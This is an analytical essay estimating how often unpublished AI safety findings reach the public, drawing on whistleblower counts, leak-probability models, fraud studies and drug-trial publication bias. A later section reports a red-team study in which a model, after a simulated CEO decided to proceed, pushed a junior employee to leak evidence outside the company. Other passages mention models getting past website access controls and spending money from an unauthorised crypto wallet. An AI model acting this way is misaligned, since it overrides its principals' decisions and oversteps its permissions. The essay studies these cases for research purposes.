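For its *Case Studies*, AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It then kept those that concerned AI safety or the companies building the most advanced models. It also tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and judged 16 relevant to safety, but it does not say how it chose the 30. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the named whistleblowers to review their entries, but did not contact the companies.

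AIWI also connects insiders with lawyers and asks readers to share the collection with anyone they know at an AI company, so it has some reason to favour cases in which speaking up achieved something. That doesn't make any entry wrong, but a case where the source took a risk and nothing happened would be less useful to the group and harder to find.

The choice of cases can change the results. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable ones. Most were outside the AI industry, and only 13% had reported anonymously, compared with 16 of the 22 cases (73%) in AIWI's collection. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure is now far outpacing named disclosure. This may be true, but AIWI searched specifically for anonymous stories from a single year, while lists of famous whistleblowers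 are bound to favour people who were named. Beri and Baker attribute their low figure to this bias in the lists. They also acknowledge that their sample, like AIWI's, leaves out people who stayed silent.

### Recounting the sixteen

AIWI's summary attributes six of the anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI. But its full list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI, plus two for Meta and one for Anthropic. The full list is probably right, because the summary's figures would bring the total to only 14. A timeline on the same page has 13 entries and omits the story about OpenAI's shortened safety tests, among others.

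The table sorts the 16 by the main information that came out.

| Main content | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | None clearly | 0 |
| Performance test results | Meta's unready Llama 4 Behemoth model | 1 |
| Incidents | Two stories about abusive images at xAI; Grok's antisemitic answers | 3 |
| Policies and processes | Meta's chatbot rules; OpenAI's shortened tests, reluctance to publish economic research, disbanded Mission Alignment team and tool for tracing leakers | 5 |
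| Business, politics and management | OpenAI's stalled Stargate data centres, subpoenas to critics and claims that Altman lied to the board; xAI's departing founders, Pentagon contract and use by the US government to monitor staff; Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | 7 |

Two of these could move into the top row. The story about OpenAI's shortened tests mentioned dangerous capabilities without naming them, and the second xAI story would count if the company's own staff measured Grok's 90% compliance with requests to undress people. So between zero and two of the 16 disclosed a safety test result.

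Of the six named cases, only Haugen's clearly disclosed internal test results, though Jones's arguably did too. Jack Poulson, the only one of the six not yet described here, resigned from Google in 2018 over Dragonfly, a censored search engine that the company was secretly building for China. He revealed concerns about the project rather than a test result. The full set of 22 cases therefore includes one clear disclosure of internal test results and at most three doubtful ones.

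Several of the 16 weren't leaks from AI companies. The source for the story about xAI's Pentagon contract was a former Pentagon official. Federal employees were among those who described how officials used Grok to scan staff messages for hostility to President Trump. The story about OpenAI's subpoenas relied largely on named leaders of the nonprofits that received them and on an OpenAI employee who objected in public. That leaves about a dozen anonymous disclosures from inside the companies.

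AIWI's total is best read as a count of news stories rather than leakers. Some of the stories had a single source, while more than 30 workers contributed to one of the stories about xAI.

### Four disclosures per company-year

Sixteen disclosures in one year from four companies average four per company. Calculating a leak rate would also require the number of serious findings each company left unpublished, since four leaks would be 40% of ten such findings but 1% of 400. None of the 16 disclosures was clearly a safety test result, so the number of leaked test results may well be zero.

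The average also depends on which companies it includes. It covers OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Anthropic because each had at least one anonymous case, and excludes Google and Microsoft because they had none that year. If the 16 stories were averaged over nine developers, the number that the Future of Life Institute graded, there would be fewer than two per company.

Even if AIWI's collection missed no leaks of safety test results, a count of zero wouldn't rule out each company leaking them about three times every four years. If leaks happened at random at that rate, four company-years would still pass without one about 5% of the time. The collection also stops in February 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the events that followed.

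### Nineteen cases and tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models by 16 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, Mills's sources had said that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation. If there were 20,000, the published cases would be equal to about 0.1% of that number, but this may not be a reliable estimate of the share of incidents that the public hears about.

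The two numbers don't form a meaningful fraction because all 19 cases are OpenAI's, while the larger figure also covers Anthropic and work by outside researchers, and includes failed attempts. OpenAI chose the 19 under a policy that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI published the 19 itself, so even a fraction made from comparable numbers would measure how much the company publishes rather than how much leaks.

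What counts as a single case also differs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, so this case evidently covers several attempts. Each attempt may be counted separately in the larger figure, so its twenty thousand incidents could amount to a few hundred distinct problems or fewer.

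Some OpenAI incidents, like Anthropic's break-ins, went unnoticed for months, so nobody could have leaked them during that time. Forlini reports that the batch OpenAI added in mid-October contained four cases from June, three of which the company learned of only in August or September. In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent some of the money.

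A usable comparison would cover one company over one period, using one definition of a serious finding. It would list every such finding that staff knew about and record whether and how each became public. At present, only the company or an auditor with full access could compile that list.

### The chance that somebody talks

Without such a list, one can try to estimate the chance of a leak from the number of people who know something. Suppose n people know about a finding, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. Any one of them stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is

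1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a finding has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a finding known to 30 people has a 26% chance of leaking within the year, and one known to 300 has a 95% chance. The chance is also 95% if 30 people have to keep the finding secret for ten years.

Nobody has measured p for AI companies. The best-known attempt to measure it in any setting is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to know whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He took three American government secrets that insiders had exposed, and estimated how many people were involved and how long each secret had lasted. He then assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, which gave him a minimum value of p for each case.

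| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping the secret. He found that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years.

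These figures imply that small groups are unlikely to leak, although newspapers reported them as proof that big secrets come out. By Grimes's calculation, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. A team of 30 would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of leaking in any year. Ross similarly notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that doesn't need to recruit more people. A few dozen people may know about a poor safety test score, and none of them has to do anything to keep it secret.

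The next table applies the simple formula to a range of values for p.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 30 people know | 300 people know | 3,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest) | 0.7% | 7% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The chance that a finding known to 300 people will leak ranges from near 0% to near 100%, depending on p. The accuracy of Grimes's estimates of p therefore matters a great deal.

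### What is wrong with the estimates

They probably aren't good enough to use for AI companies. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones didn't. If ten agencies had each kept a secret like PRISM for six years and only one of the secrets had leaked, p would be roughly a seventh of the published figure. Grimes acknowledges this bias may exist but thinks his other choices more than offset it.

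The most important of those choices was to count whole workforces. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and the 6,700 for Tuskegee come from recent staffing of the whole public health service. Most of these people presumably knew nothing. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher, at about 0.04%. Counting everyone therefore makes p too low, the opposite of the first error, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

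For AI companies, the number of people who actually knew matters more than usual, because the natural choice for n in the formula is the number of people who have seen a result. Combining that n with a p calculated from whole workforces would make leaks look much rarer than they are.

The three cases also differ greatly. Edward Snowden took great personal risks to expose PRISM, whereas the doctors who ran the Tuskegee study had described it openly in medical journals. Another philosopher, M Dentith, has pointed out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in them. Hagen replies that they were still insiders, which seems right. If so, n should include everyone in a position to find out, which at an AI company could mean anybody in the right internal chat channel as well as the testers.

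The first version of Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. It showed the chance that 5,000 ageing conspirators would be exposed rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling as they died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed out the mistake, and *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed it within weeks. The results for groups of constant size, including all those above, did not change.

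A second problem remains after the correction. Grimes calculates the probability of at least one leak in a year, which can't exceed 1, but then uses it as the average number of leaks per year, which has no such limit. For very large groups, the result therefore depends on whether he counts in years or weeks. In 2016 he estimated that a secret kept by 714,000 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used practically the same p, converted to a weekly rate, and estimated only 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees. The larger number of employees explains little of the difference. For groups of a few hundred, the yearly and weekly calculations agree almost exactly, so this flaw matters less for AI companies than the doubts about p.

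The value of p is also unlikely to stay the same from year to year. Little Atoms magazine made this objection to Grimes, noting that some secrets matter less over time. A worrying test result is probably most likely to leak just before a launch, when a leak might still stop the launch. Two years later, the company may have withdrawn the model, and few reporters would be interested.

### When people don't decide independently

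The formula also assumes that employees decide independently, which is not very realistic because colleagues share managers and lawyers and talk to one another.

Suppose again that 300 people know about a finding and that p averages 1%, but that p varies from year to year. In four years out of five, morale is good or fear is high and nobody would consider leaking. In the fifth year, each person has a 5% chance of leaking, so a leak is almost certain and about 15 people talk. The overall chance of a leak in a given year is then about 20% instead of 95%.

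Known disclosures from AI companies tend to come in groups. Eight people described OpenAI's shortened tests, for example, and Mills had more than two dozen sources for her story about unreleased models. This is partly because reporters look for more sources once they have the first. Some organisations also seem to have whistleblowers repeatedly. In at least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation had been the subject of whistleblowing before, although most of these organisations were very large and would have had more cases anyway.

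A company can also change p, each employee's yearly chance of leaking, for all its staff at once. If dismissals like the three at OpenAI cut p from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that a finding known to 300 people leaks that year would fall from 95% to 26%.

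## What surveys and experiments show about people who know of a problem

Nobody has measured how likely an AI company employee is to leak a finding, but there is a good deal of evidence on people in similar positions. Researchers have asked workers in many industries whether they reported wrongdoing they saw, identified who exposed 216 American frauds, and observed what students did when a scientist asked them to do something unethical. In 2026, they also tested how an AI model responded when it found a safety problem that its company wanted to ignore.

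### Most people tell their own organisation

In 2011, 45% of American employees said they had seen misconduct at work in the past year, and 65% of those said they had reported it, according to the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012). The centre, which began these surveys in 1994, is now part of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit whose *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the American reporting rate at 69%, the highest so far.

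In these surveys, reporting usually means telling a manager. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), a bulletin from the Office of Internal Audit and Ethics of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians (EBCI) government, reproduces the Initiative's 2021 figures. Of those who reported misconduct, 44% told their supervisor, 27% another manager, 25% the ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources. Some told more than one of these, and 70% reported it within a week.

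All four recipients work for the organisation, so a reporting rate of 69% is compatible with a leak rate close to zero. A tester at an AI company who tells the head of the team about an alarming result counts as having reported it, but has probably only done what the job requires.

People who disclose a problem outside their organisation have usually raised it internally first. About three-quarters of those who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had done so. Award winners are an unusual group, but most of the insiders in the older industries did the same. The number of leaks therefore depends partly on how managers respond to internal complaints.

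The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) used surveys from 1992 and 2010 to examine whistleblowing among federal employees. According to the Government Publishing Office's summary of the study, employees were more likely to tell management about a problem if they believed that managers wanted to know and would act.

Many people who know of a problem tell nobody. In a 2024 global survey by the accountancy firm EY, 19% of employees said they had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years. The American figures for 2011 imply a similar share, since roughly a third of the 45% who saw misconduct did not report it, or about 16% of all employees. Among board members in EY's survey, the figure was 43%. Directors may hear about more problems, but they were also more likely than employees to feel pressure not to report them (65% against 50%). This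 matters for AI companies because the people with the fullest view of the test results are often senior.

### How many suffer for it

In 2018 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative reported that 44% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. Jaeger's summary of the 2023 survey puts the global figure at 46% in both 2020 and 2023. But according to JD Supra's *ECI’s Global Business Ethics Survey*, the American rate doubled again between 2017 and 2020, which would bring it to between 80% and 90%.

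The fourfold rise in reported retaliation in the United States over seven years seems too large to be explained by employers' behaviour alone. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021) measures retaliation as employees perceive it, so the rise may partly reflect changes in what people count as retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board found a lower rate in 2010, when about a third of federal employees who felt that others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats, according to the National Law Review. It seems reasonable to estimate that between a third and a half of people who report internally experience some form of retaliation, from being snubbed to being dismissed.

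These surveys apply best to AI employees who see their company break a rule. The misconduct that Americans most often reported seeing in 2020 included managers lying to employees, conflicts of interest, improper hiring, abusive behaviour and health violations. An AI company's lie to a regulator about a test would fit this list, but a model's alarmingly high score on a hacking test would not, because measuring it is not misconduct. If the company then decides that its safeguards are good enough and releases the model, a tester who disagrees has seen what they consider a bad decision, and might well answer "no" if a survey asked whether they had observed misconduct.

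### Who exposes corporate fraud

Surveys measure how many people say they spoke up, but not how often the information then became public. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales worked backwards from frauds that were already public. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and removed those that looked frivolous. For each of the 216 remaining cases, they read about 800 news articles to find out whose actions first led to the fraud's exposure.

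In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The table shows who it was in the other 152. Short sellers are investors who profit when a share price falls.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
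| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities regulator | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Employees were the largest group but exposed only 12% of all 216 frauds, which may be an underestimate. Dyck and colleagues credited a journalist only if the article mentioned no other source, and they acknowledge that an employee could have secretly tipped off the journalist. They also gave no credit to insiders who came forward after a scandal had begun. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. By the same rule, Hugging Face would be credited with exposing the break-in by OpenAI's agents, regardless of what insiders later told reporters.

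Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. More than a third of the employees in the study concealed their identity. The 82% is much higher than the survey figures, which suggests that reporting a problem outside the company is riskier than telling a manager. But these were large frauds that made the news, so companies may have had more reason to punish the people who revealed them.

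Employees would probably account for a larger share of disclosures at an AI company. Analysts and short sellers can study published accounts, and industry regulators can often demand documents, but few outsiders have comparable access to unpublished safety tests. Employees would not necessarily disclose more often, since their share would be larger because fewer outsiders are looking.

### What money and legal protection changed

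American law rewards people who reveal fraud against the government with 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds and 14% of other frauds. Three of the lawsuits had already produced rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

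Rewards do not seem to have attracted more false accusations, since the courts dismissed or the companies cheaply settled a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits in healthcare (37%) than elsewhere (58%). Neither heavy regulation nor fewer layers of management explained why healthcare employees spoke up more. This is fairly good evidence that money matters, although the 41% is only seven frauds out of 17. If outsiders had exposed two of the seven first, the figure would have been 29%.

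Strengthening protection from dismissal had no visible effect. After Congress did so in July 2002, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. The 13% is based on five frauds, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is worth little to someone whose colleagues shun them, or whose employer goes bankrupt once the fraud is known.

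The healthcare result doesn't transfer directly to AI safety. A reward paid as a share of recovered money depends on someone owing money, and a company that releases a risky model without breaking a law may owe nothing. Rewards or protections in an AI bill would have to cover dangers as well as fraud to have a similar effect on people who know of a worrying test result.

### The frauds nobody found

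The 216 cases have the same weakness as the famous leaks, because they include only frauds that came out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many did not, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and about a fifth of large American companies.

After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers also suspected that these companies might have committed fraud. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, looking at frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

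Suppose that 9% of the companies in each group were committing fraud, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered every case among the former Andersen clients. If outsiders caught 3% of the other companies, they must have missed two-thirds of the frauds there. In general,

share of frauds detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The estimated share of frauds that are detected varied with what counted as fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors had detected to 34% for corrected accounts, 47% for shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements, and 52% for cases in which the securities regulator took action. The best estimate, which combined the first two, was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that estimate, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Earlier research had put the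 figure between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

The method assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, and that those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case the true detection rate is even lower than a third. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, the estimated rate would be too low. This second problem is the more serious worry, given Andersen's reputation after Enron, but the evidence supports the assumption. Andersen's clients had looked no more suspicious than other companies between 1998 and 2000, and outsiders caught fraud in both groups at similar rates between 2004 and 2006, after the extra attention had faded.

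A smaller problem is that the best estimate draws on 168 corrected accounts but only 21 frauds that auditors detected. Companies sometimes correct their accounts after an honest mistake or a disagreement between auditors, so the estimate is partly a detection rate for bad accounting rather than fraud.

The two studies together suggest that employees expose roughly 4% of all frauds, if a third of frauds come out and employees are the first to expose 12% of those. The estimate rises to about 6% with the 47% detection rate for shareholder lawsuits, which is closer to the definition in the earlier study. Counting secret tips to journalists would raise both figures. Both are still far below the 69% of employees who say they report misconduct, mainly because telling a manager rarely makes anything public.

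The figure for AI safety findings could be higher or lower than 4% to 6%. Fraud leaves traces in accounts, and investors who lose money look for them, whereas an unpublished test result may leave no trace outside the company. But some safety researchers joined AI companies because they worry about the technology, and they may be more willing to speak up than the average accountant.

Anthropic's search of its own records after the Hugging Face break-in resembled the Andersen comparison on a small scale. But Anthropic was checking itself, and there was no comparison group of companies under ordinary scrutiny.

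### What people expect to do, and what they do

People's answers about their own courage may not be reliable. In an experiment published in 2012, psychologists at VU University in Amsterdam compared what some students said they would do with what others did.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students, then told them an invented story. He said that in a study in Rome, he and a colleague had left six people unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and two had asked to stop, but the scientists had carried on to avoid spoiling their data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write a message persuading their friends to take part. The message had to sound enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave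 out the harmful effects.

The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes to think, then for seven more in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee. Students who thought the study unethical could put an anonymous form in the mailbox. The psychologists described the situation in detail to 138 other students and asked what they and the average student would do.

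| | Write the message | Refuse | Report the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions about themselves | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Their predictions about the average student | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| What students did | 77% | 14% | 9% |

Only 14 students reported the experimenter, and nine of them had also written the message, so to him they would have looked obedient. Standard personality tests did not distinguish the students who reported from those who obeyed or refused, but with 14 students in the group, the tests could have detected only large differences.

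The 9% and the 65% to 69% in the workplace surveys measure different things. The surveys count people who had already decided that something was misconduct, while some of the students may have seen nothing wrong, or trusted the committee to stop the study. The students also had ten minutes to report, whereas some employees in the surveys took up to a month. Still, people probably overstate how often they report wrongdoing.

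It is unclear whether AI employees would speak up more often than the students did. The students risked almost nothing, since the form was anonymous and they had no salary or shares to lose and no confidentiality agreement to break. But an AI researcher has weeks to think, understands the danger better and can talk to colleagues who share the worry. The experiment shows most clearly that people's predictions about speaking up are unreliable, so if most AI researchers said in a survey that they would speak up about a catastrophic risk, we would learn very little about how many would.

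### What AI employees say

Surveys of AI employees have barely begun. AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns staff know about, how they judge those concerns, where they could raise them and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report on the findings.

The survey is unlikely to establish how often leaks happen. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies. To guard against impostors without identifying anybody, the survey includes questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer. Employees who are worried about safety may be especially keen to take part, while the most frightened may stay away. The answers could still be very useful for finding out which obstacles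 are most common.

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. The letter came within weeks of the news that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025). It shows that some employees saw the lack of protection for reporting legal but dangerous activity as a practical problem, though 13 volunteers can't show how common that concern is.

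Internal channels may not reassure employees. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's internal channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute. An employee might reasonably doubt that this team wants to hear about a problem, and the survey of federal workers suggests that people's beliefs about whether their reports are welcome affect whether they report. Fear can also change quickly, so a survey from before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers might already be out of date.

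### When the insider is an AI model

AI companies increasingly give their own models access to internal messages and research files, so a model can also come across unpublished findings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested how models behave in invented situations of this kind.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 assisted a fictional safety team at Anthropic under the name Atlas. The researchers let it read the team's files, calendars and chats, and told it to be honest and helpful and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The scenario led it to discover conflicting results in a safety test of a Claude model that the company was about to release.

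Atlas first told members of the team and then emailed a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The simulated Amodei replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would go ahead. Atlas answered that it respected his right to decide, but then tried to contact outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, urged her to take it outside the company and helped her leak it.

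This order of events closely resembles the human cases, in which people usually went to their managers first. The scenario is also closer to the situation at an AI company than any of the surveys or fraud studies, because the secret was an unpublished safety result and the chief executive was apparently entitled to release the model.

But the test can't show how often a model would do this at work. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for bad behaviour by inventing situations, playing them out with different models using an automated tool, and reading the transcripts for striking failures. To estimate how often a behaviour occurred, they ran a scenario 20 times with each model and had another AI model classify the results. If a model showed the behaviour in eight of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. They also warn that they adjusted scenarios to suit particular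 models, and that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test.

Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. This is a fair objection to claims about how often models leak information, especially since the instructions practically invited Atlas to act on its conscience. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a model can leak information at all, because nobody had told Atlas to do so.

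In another scenario, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it helped him remove the payment from the records. In another, it told the company's lawyer and warned the investors, after the founder had ordered it to stop. Small differences in what a model reads first may determine which it does.

The test isn't evidence of how human employees would behave either, because Jenny was simulated too. A real junior employee might have refused, or reported Atlas to a manager. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, pointed out that much of Jenny's motivation to leak came from the AI, which makes it hard to say who was responsible. An investigator tracing such a leak would probably find Jenny's messages but might never learn that a model had suggested the leak.

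Anthropic described the results as "clear misaligned behaviour" that needed further study and mitigation, so it will presumably train later models not to leak, or limit what they can send outside the company. That would be sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it has found a cover-up could do a lot of damage. But the public would still depend on human employees to reveal findings that a company keeps confidential.

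## What is missing when published results are compared with the full record

Nobody keeps a list of corporate frauds, so researchers could only estimate how many never came out. For drug trials, they have much closer to a full list. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, about every trial it intends to rely on, and must do so before it knows the result. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's files with the medical journals and count what is missing.

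### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared published results with the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials, in which 12,564 patients took either the drug or a placebo. For each trial, the company had told the FDA in advance how it would measure success. It later handed over the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians used it to check the company's analysis. A company therefore couldn't hide a failed trial from the FDA or switch to a more flattering measure afterwards.

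The researchers then looked for each trial in the journals. They searched databases and reference lists, asked the manufacturers, and finally sent them certified letters with a deadline. If they found no publication, they counted the trial as unpublished.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
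| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 48 (94%) had succeeded. The FDA judged that 51% of all 74 trials had succeeded. In the trials reported by the 11 papers that contradicted the FDA, the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on the measure the company had chosen in advance. Nine of these papers left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

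Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They measured benefit by effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

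Missing trials seem to explain a little over half of this. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. Flattering descriptions of the published trials explain the rest. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so the drugs worked, but less well than the journals led doctors to believe.

The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so editors can't have rejected them just for being small. But Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once, and some of the "unpublished" trials had probably appeared in those.

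Even the FDA's files aren't complete. Turner and colleagues studied only approved drugs, so their count excludes drugs companies abandoned after bad results. The FDA also doesn't release everything it holds. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a separate analysis of six antidepressants, found that the released files lacked the average improvement for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

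Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case, because studies that used the same method on drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found less reporting bias. But the problem is widespread. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples for 40 medical conditions.

### Why a gap alone does not show bias

The method is to count the tests carried out and the tests that reached the public, then compare the publication rates for good and bad results. The comparison matters because even a large gap between the two counts might be harmless if good and bad results are published at similar rates.

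Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, runs 100 safety tests and publishes the results of 60. Of the 100 tests, 80 have reassuring results and 20 have worrying ones.

| | Reassuring | Worrying | Share worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Published regardless of result | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Published selectively | 57 | 3 | 5% |

Forty results are missing either way. If Larkfield chooses which to publish without regard to the results, readers know less than they could but still get an accurate picture. If it favours good results, they will think its model is four times safer than the tests found. Someone who sees only the 60 published results can't tell which happened.

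In the antidepressant study, 97% of the positive trials appeared in a journal as positive, while only 8% of the other trials appeared as not positive. Positive trials were therefore about 12 times as likely to be reported accurately in a journal. That ratio is uncertain because there were only 74 trials, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 22, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

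### What registration changed

Few people will search a regulator's files, so governments and journals have tried to make the list of trials public from the start. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, opened in 2000. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that journals would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months the following year. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post the results.

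Reporting seems to have improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier study for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 successful trials appeared in journals as successes. Of the 15 unsuccessful ones, seven (47%) appeared as failures, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The effect size in the journals was 0.29 instead of 0.24, half the exaggeration found before. When the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

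Most of the remaining bias involved one drug, vilazodone. Journals published both of its successful trials but none of its five unsuccessful ones. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. The researchers found no bias for the two newest drugs.

Registration seems to have helped among the 30 newer trials. All 22 with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one never did. But the trials without numbers may be older, from a time when fewer companies published their failures. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to much of the improvement anyway.

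Registering a clinical trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the results. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked the 4,209 trials whose results were legally due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results within the one-year limit for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for another 964. The remaining 1,523 had no results on the register, although some may have appeared in journals.

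The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. However, DeVito and colleagues found that compliance was not improving and thought this was likely because regulators did not enforce the law. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the uncollected fines had passed $5 billion.

Drug and device companies were more likely to meet the deadline than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government did worst, posting results on time for 31% of its own trials. It had less to gain from hiding a failure than a drug company did, so neglect probably explains many of the missing results.

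Still, the register let people count those 1,523 trials and identify who was responsible for each. Before registration, an outsider might not have known that an unreported trial had taken place.

### Why nobody can do this for AI

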